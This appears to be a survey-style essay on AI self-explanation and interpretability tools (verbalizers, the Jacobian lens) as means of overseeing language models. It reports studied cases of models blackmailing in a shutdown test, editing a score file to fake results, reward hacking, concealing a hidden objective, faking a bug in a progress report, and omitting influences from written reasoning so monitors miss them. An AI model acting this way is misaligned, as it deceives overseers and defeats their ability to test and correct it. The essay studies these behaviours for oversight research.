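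Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has only finitely many states, and each of its properties can in principle be described by a list of states, though the list may be very long. But a practical version of the argument still works. An activation in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are about 10^19,728 possible activations. A natural language autoencoder's description is limited to roughly 500 tokens, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are only 10^2,500 possible texts of that length. That is too few to give each possible activation its own description, let alone each property.

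This means a short description can't report every coordinate exactly, but it doesn't show that a model uses anything people couldn't understand. Most possible activations never occur, and tiny differences between activations may not matter. Pierucci and colleagues accept that whether trained models contain xeno-representations is an empirical question.

A missing concept also can't explain why models don't report the formats that researchers have already found. People have the concepts of Tuesday and a circle, so "I encode Tuesday as a position on a circle" is easy to understand. If a model can't report this accurately, it more likely lacks a link between the encoding and the words that describe it.

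Conversely, a representation might have a very simple format, such as a single direction, but content that has no human name. Pierucci and colleagues treat the form of a representation and its accessibility to human concepts as separate questions. They also note that researchers can refer to a representation by its coordinates or an identifier before they understand it. A model that could say "something strong is active along direction 5,012 in the middle layers" would be reporting strength and location but not content. Such a report could be useful when no description of the content is available.

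### Training that targets format

To train a model to report its coding scheme, experimenters would need correct answers about format. They could start from the invented week described earlier. They would train many variants of one model, each on several invented sets of items, such as days, ranks and families, pushing some sets onto a circle, others onto a line, and others into separate codes. They would then measure each arrangement, change the activations to check that the model uses it, and take the results as the correct answers.

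They would next train one reporting adapter, shared by every variant, to answer questions such as "How do you encode the days of this week?" A separate adapter for each variant could memorise that variant's answers. With a shared adapter, the answer has to depend on something that differs between variants.

The adapter must not be able to infer the format from the type of content. If every repeating set lay on a circle, the adapter could learn to output "circle" whenever the input involved a week. Some invented weeks would therefore need separate codes, and some sets without any natural order would need to lie on a circle. In the notation used for reports, F must not be predictable from C or X.

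The important tests would use encodings absent from the adapter's training. The easiest would use new variants of familiar shapes, with new sets of items. A harder test would use a new shape, such as a helix after training on only lines and circles. If the model correctly described the helix as "a circle that also moves steadily in one direction", it would be doing more than choosing from a list of memorised labels.

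The experimenters would also repeat the earlier test, in which they change a finished variant's code, using the same controls and leaving the reporting adapter unchanged.

Other models should also report on the same variants. The first would receive only the variant's questions and answers. If it named the code as accurately as the variant did, the code could be inferred from the variant's behaviour alone. The second would also receive the variant's activations, through an adapter like the one Meng and colleagues used. If it matched the variant's own reports, the variant would have no advantage beyond access to its activations. Without the adapter, a difference between their reports might only reflect the coordinates that the variant and its reporter share.

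A model that succeeded would be introspecting, in the sense used here, if it answered from its own processing and its answer changed with its code. It would also have privileged access, as Aoki and colleagues define it, if an observer with only the input and output texts couldn't do as well. The case would be weaker if the experimenter had to paste activations into the model's prompt, because the model would then be examining data about itself.

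It would probably fail Song and colleagues' stricter definition, because an outsider with access to the activations would need very little computation to calculate the 21 distances between the seven days and recognise a circle.

Success also wouldn't show that models could report their formats before the training, because the training may have created that ability. Researchers have the same doubt about models trained to detect injections. To find out whether any link between code and words existed before the training, the experimenters would have to ask the variants the same questions without the reporting adapter.

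## Self-explanation as an oversight tool

A company that wants to know whether its model is safe can ask the model, read its activations or test its behaviour. Asking is the easiest, but it helps only if the model can answer the kind of question being asked. Many of an overseer's questions are about content, but others are about format, and no current model has shown that it can answer those.

| Overseer's question | What the answer must state | How to find out today |
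|---|---|---|
| Do you think this is a test? | Content | Ask, then compare with internal readings |
| Did the professor's opinion change your answer? | Content and its effect on the answer | Run the model again without the opinion |
| If we edit one fact, will similar facts change too? | Coding scheme | Make the edit and test the similar facts |
| Which layers should we monitor? | Location | Try probes at different layers |
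| Which direction should the probe watch? | Exact coordinates | Train the probe on labelled activations |
| Will the probe still work after retraining? | Coordinates before and after | Run the old probe on the new model |

Suppose retraining rotated a model's activations and adjusted the rest of the network to match. A probe with its old weights would give wrong readings. The model would answer every question as before, so asking it would not reveal the problem. Real retraining is messier, and some tools still work afterward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their verbalizers, which describe activations in words, seem to transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

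### What models noticed but did not say

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, it may behave worse with real users. Models sometimes mention the suspicion, but they could also have it without mentioning it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of abilities. They ran the verbalizer at 50 random tokens of Claude's responses in each transcript, and counted Claude as aware in that transcript if at least one description referred to a test.

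This measure flagged Claude as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 Claude never mentioned a test. One false description among 50 would be enough to misclassify a transcript, and verbalizers make false claims. But the measure flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's internal coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

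The researchers couldn't check directly what Claude believed, so they tested whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made it in a lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences could be due to chance. It also rose and fell as expected when they pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested. This is weaker evidence, because the push adds information about tests directly to the activations that the verbalizer reads.

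Asking Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test might not have revealed what it had noticed while responding. A model that rereads the whole conversation may notice clues it had missed, and a deceptive model might lie.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to study a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. The model learns that the executive who plans to shut it down that day is having an affair. According to Anthropic, earlier Claude models sometimes responded with blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never does. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails.

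The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments of this kind, and ran six versions of the test 30 times each. The share of runs in which the model's output described the scenario as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from 0 of 180 to 13 of 180. In most runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail was wrong, so suspicion of a test was only part of the reason for its good behaviour. One would also want to know whether removing 28 unrelated directions leads to blackmail.

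In this test, the model usually stated its suspicion anyway. The lens was more useful in an audit of Opus 4.6, where the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model wrote the false values.

Internal readings can also make a model look less deceptive. In another audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a tool for a calculation whose answer was 491, but the auditors had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that Claude had already worked out 491 before using the tool. They mentioned deception only at the answer, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took as a sign that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method for tracing computations also found that Claude had calculated the answer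 in advance.

### Two models trained to misbehave

These tools are easier to judge on models whose faults are known. Researchers trained one such model on invented documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it on real coding tasks. It learned reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and began to misbehave in other ways too. Later safety training made it behave well in chats but not when it worked on code as an agent.

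Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens at each stage of this training, using 40 ordinary coding requests. They made each response begin with "I" and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens's output at that point. They found almost none in a model without the special training but many in the reward-hacking model, even when the request was just for a program to check credit card numbers.

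The words were already common after the model read the documents, before it received any reward for cheating. So they don't prove that the model meant to deceive the user who wanted the credit card program. They may partly show that it had come to associate coding with deceit. An auditor would still want to know that, but would need other evidence to conclude that a particular program contained sabotage.

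The other model had a hidden objective. Its training included documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the automatic graders that companies use to train chatbots. The study listed 52 supposed biases of these graders, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and to conceal this. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" at the start of its responses to all three kinds of prompt tested, including neutral ones such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a model without the objective.

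Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave a similar model to auditing agents, which were Claude models with various tools. Agents that could talk to the model and use a verbalizer were able to discover the reason for its behavior without seeing its training data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models.

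But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the misbehaving model, so its weights already contained information about the study, and it may have drawn on them as well as on the activation it was describing. This matters little to an auditor who just wants a lead, but it weakens the result as evidence about what the activation encoded. A verbalizer trained on a later layer named individual biases but never connected them to reward models. When agents could search the early training text, they often found the invented study almost immediately, and the verbalizer gave them no further advantage.

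### Omissions in written reasoning

Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested whether the written reasoning mentions what influenced the answer. They added hints to exam questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured option D, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When further training led models to exploit hints more, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

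Young repeated the test on 12 open models with 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so low rates are not inevitable. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency (35.5%) or to someone's opinion (53.9%) less often than some other kinds. Comparisons between studies need care, because Young found in other work that classifying the same responses with a different method could change the overall rate by 12.9 percentage points.

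A model might also have picked the hinted option anyway, by chance or through its own mistake. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, and hints that point to a wrong answer.

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when models gave opposite answers to the same question, the reasoning behind those answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning behind matching answers. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly when its answer did.

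Some researchers replied that omissions occur when the model can answer without writing out its reasoning, in which case the text may be a justification added afterwards. On this view, reasoning that the model needs should be much more revealing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with diagnosis problems so hard that the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without written reasoning.

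They removed one fact about the patient at a time and measured how often the model still reached the correct diagnosis. Suppose it succeeds 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it. The smallest share of its correct answers that depended on sex is then:

(0.50 − 0.40) / 0.50 = 20%

In the real experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and one clinical attribute at least 24%. These influences almost never appeared in the written reasoning. Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need to write down one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another fact affects the answer in a single unwritten step. They expect such omissions to become rare when a fact requires many consecutive steps of its own.

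An overseer who finds no mention of sex in the reasoning can't conclude that sex had no effect. The omission isn't a false statement, and nobody had asked these models to list every influence.

This source of evidence may also be shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) collects what developers disclosed up to October 2026. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind said its Gemini 4 Argon was more challenging to monitor than past models, though it still found the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. If models do more of their reasoning in their activations, overseers will depend more on readings of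 the models' internals or on the models' answers to direct questions.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may know things its overseers don't, and the overseers may want to train it to report what it knows. Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. It is hard because the overseers can only reward answers they believe are correct.

Suppose a company trains a reporter, which could be the model itself or a second model, to say whether a program has a security flaw. Human reviewers label 1,000 programs as training data. One possible reporter translates what the model represents about each program, and another predicts what the reviewers would conclude. If the reviewers are right about all 1,000, both reporters get a perfect score.

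Later, the model writes a program with a flaw that it represents but that no reviewer would find. The translator reports the flaw and the imitator doesn't. Nothing in the training favoured the translator. If the reviewers had mislabelled ten training programs that the model understood correctly, the imitator would have scored 1,000 and the translator 990, so training would have favoured the imitator.

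Verbalizers avoid part of this problem because their main training doesn't depend on what a person would believe. But they first learn from summaries in which another Claude model, given only the text, guesses what a language model reading it would be thinking. An imitator would produce the same guesses, and a verbalizer could keep some of them if they don't hurt the reconstruction.

An experimenter can sometimes avoid the problem by asking about a fact that she can establish without any self-report. Denamganaï did this with hints. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B answered B to a question without a hint, and D when the prompt said that a professor favoured D. When the prompt said that the professor favoured B, the model still answered B. The two conversations with hints look alike, because in both the model gives the answer the professor favoured. The experimenter needs the run without a hint to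 see that the professor's opinion changed the answer in only one of them.

Denamganaï knew from that run that a simple probe had detected the hint's effect and that the verbalizers' descriptions had left it out. The probe scored 0.73 for Qwen on one set of exam questions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A reporter could score 0.82 on Qwen's cases, better than the probe, by claiming that the hint mattered whenever it pointed to a wrong answer. This shortcut requires knowing the subject of the exam but nothing about Qwen. Denamganaï therefore also made the comparison using only cases with wrong hints, so the shortcut did no better than chance. The method works only for causes that an experimenter can remove, which excludes a model's intentions.

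Questions about format have an advantage here because researchers can label the training examples by measuring the codes. If the model uses a mixture of codes like the one proposed for the invented weeks, an imitator that gives only the answers people expect will often be wrong. Overseers would still have to check that a reporter trained on such questions is equally accurate about things they can't measure, such as whether the model intends to deceive them.

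### Training on reports

Training a model to give better reports can change the state it is reporting on. Gurnee and colleagues did this deliberately with a technique they call counterfactual reflection training. They collected 10,000 unfinished tasks by Claude Haiku 4.5, stopped each at a random turn, and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku wrote the answers itself using principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answers without the principles.

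They tested the trained model without asking it to reflect. In one test, it took over from an agent on 27 tasks in which the agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one, and it had to write a progress report. A grader scored each report from 0 for openly admitting the fake to 1 for presenting it as real. The average fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In another test, the model's instructions gave it a professional role with a hidden aim, such as exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. Its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05.

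After training, the lens showed more words such as "ethical" and "truth" before the model began to write. Removing 176 directions for such words raised the trained model's dishonesty score from 0.07 to 0.22, close to the untrained model's score of 0.25, which did not change. In the test with hidden aims, removing 63 directions undid less of the improvement, raising the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 and the untrained model's from 0.38 to 0.48.

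The training improved Haiku's behaviour largely by changing what it represented. It didn't train Haiku to describe itself accurately, since nobody checked the reflections against its activations. A self-report from Haiku that it is thinking about honesty may now be true because training changed its internal state to match the words. That is good for the user, but it makes the report less useful as a measurement of that state, because Haiku has learned to give such answers and might give them even where training failed to change the state.

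Other training changes only what the model reports. Davies and Bearman warn that if developers penalise certain content in written reasoning, models may learn to hide bad intentions while still acting on them. For example, a model that writes "I'll edit the score file" and then does it can avoid the penalty by dropping the sentence, which is a smaller change than learning to improve the system. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists further risks, such as graders accidentally seeing the reasoning. Even a reward for the final answer alone may affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both.

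Rewarding good reports is more likely to improve the state being reported when the report and the behaviour depend on the same representations, and when the model can't earn the reward by changing its words alone. The first condition may not hold, since some of Atkinson and colleagues' fine-tuned models used largely different parts of the network to make choices and to report preferences. Developers can check by testing the behaviour when nobody asks for a report, as Gurnee and colleagues did. They should also keep at least one internal measurement out of the training, because a model rewarded for a low reading on a deception probe may learn to deceive in a way that the probe can't detect.

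### Testing an explanation

In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the recommended uses of self-explanations include suggesting hypotheses and deciding what to investigate first. The survey also proposes several checks, such as intervening on the supposed cause, comparing the explanation with other interpretability methods, and rephrasing the question to see whether the answer changes. Rephrasing alone is a weak check, because a model can confabulate consistently. Claude might say that it carries the 1 however one asks how it adds. A stronger procedure has four steps:

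1. Ask the model for an explanation and record exactly what it claims.
2. Work out what should happen under an intervention if the claim is true, and what should happen if a likely alternative is true.
3. Carry out the intervention, along with an equally large change that shouldn't matter.
4. Give an outside model the same conversation and compare its explanation with the first model's.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiment with odd numbers covers most of these steps. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions, contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. It answered "42" and didn't mention the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

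The explanation in this case came from the verbalizer, whose descriptions suggested that Claude knew even numbers would earn a reward. But the formula might only have made Claude think of even numbers. To test which was true, the researchers used the method that had changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude's couplet. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to Claude's activations at the end of the formula. The edited descriptions still mentioned even numbers, so Claude should have kept choosing them if the formula had only made it think of them, and switched away from them if it was responding to the reward.

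Claude gave odd numbers much more often after this change than it did with a random vector added, and it still always answered with a number. This supports the reward-based explanation, at least in this set-up. However, the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the experiment didn't seem to work through Anthropic's public interface.

The researchers didn't compare the verbalizer with an outside model, but one would probably have done just as well, because anyone who read the formula could guess that it caused the even number. The verbalizer's explanation was probably correct, but it added little to what the overseer could already see in the conversation.

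In an earlier case, a version of Opus 4.6 that was still in training answered an English message in Russian. The word "vodka" in the message did not seem to be the cause, because the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian before that word, and Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced it with "champagne". They then suspected a fault in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. The descriptions led them to a cause that the conversation alone would probably not have revealed.

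### When to ask and when to measure

The main argument for investing in self-explanation is that it takes far fewer resources than reading a model's internals. Barez and colleagues point out that anyone with a chat window can ask a model for an explanation, without special tools or access to its weights. By comparison, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed a day and a half on 16 high-end chips for the main training of one verbalizer, for a model with 27 billion parameters. The verbalizer also has to write a separate description for every activation, which makes it impractical to cover every token of a long conversation. Auditors could use the model's own answers to decide where to look.

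This could eventually apply to format too. A large model has too many layers and concepts for researchers to examine them all. If a trained model could report that it probably stores two chemicals in nearly the same way, engineers who wanted to remove its knowledge of one would know to check the other. They would still have to measure the codes, but fewer of them.

The case for relying on measurement is strongest when a model has a reason to mislead. Barez and colleagues say that self-reports can't provide formal guarantees or establish that a model has no hidden objective. For most questions about format, an engineer with the weights can also measure the answer directly, in less time than it would take to train a model to report it and then check the report.

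Measurements are incomplete as well. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a model might misbehave in a well-practised way without using the representations that the lens can read. Finding no suspicious words with the lens is therefore some evidence against deception, but does not rule it out.

An overseer should also treat a model's admission that it suspected a test differently from a denial. A false admission wastes some of the developers' time, but a false denial may lead them to trust the test and release a model that behaves worse with real users. Even if a model's self-reports are unreliable, its admissions are therefore worth following up, and its denials are no reason to skip the internal check.
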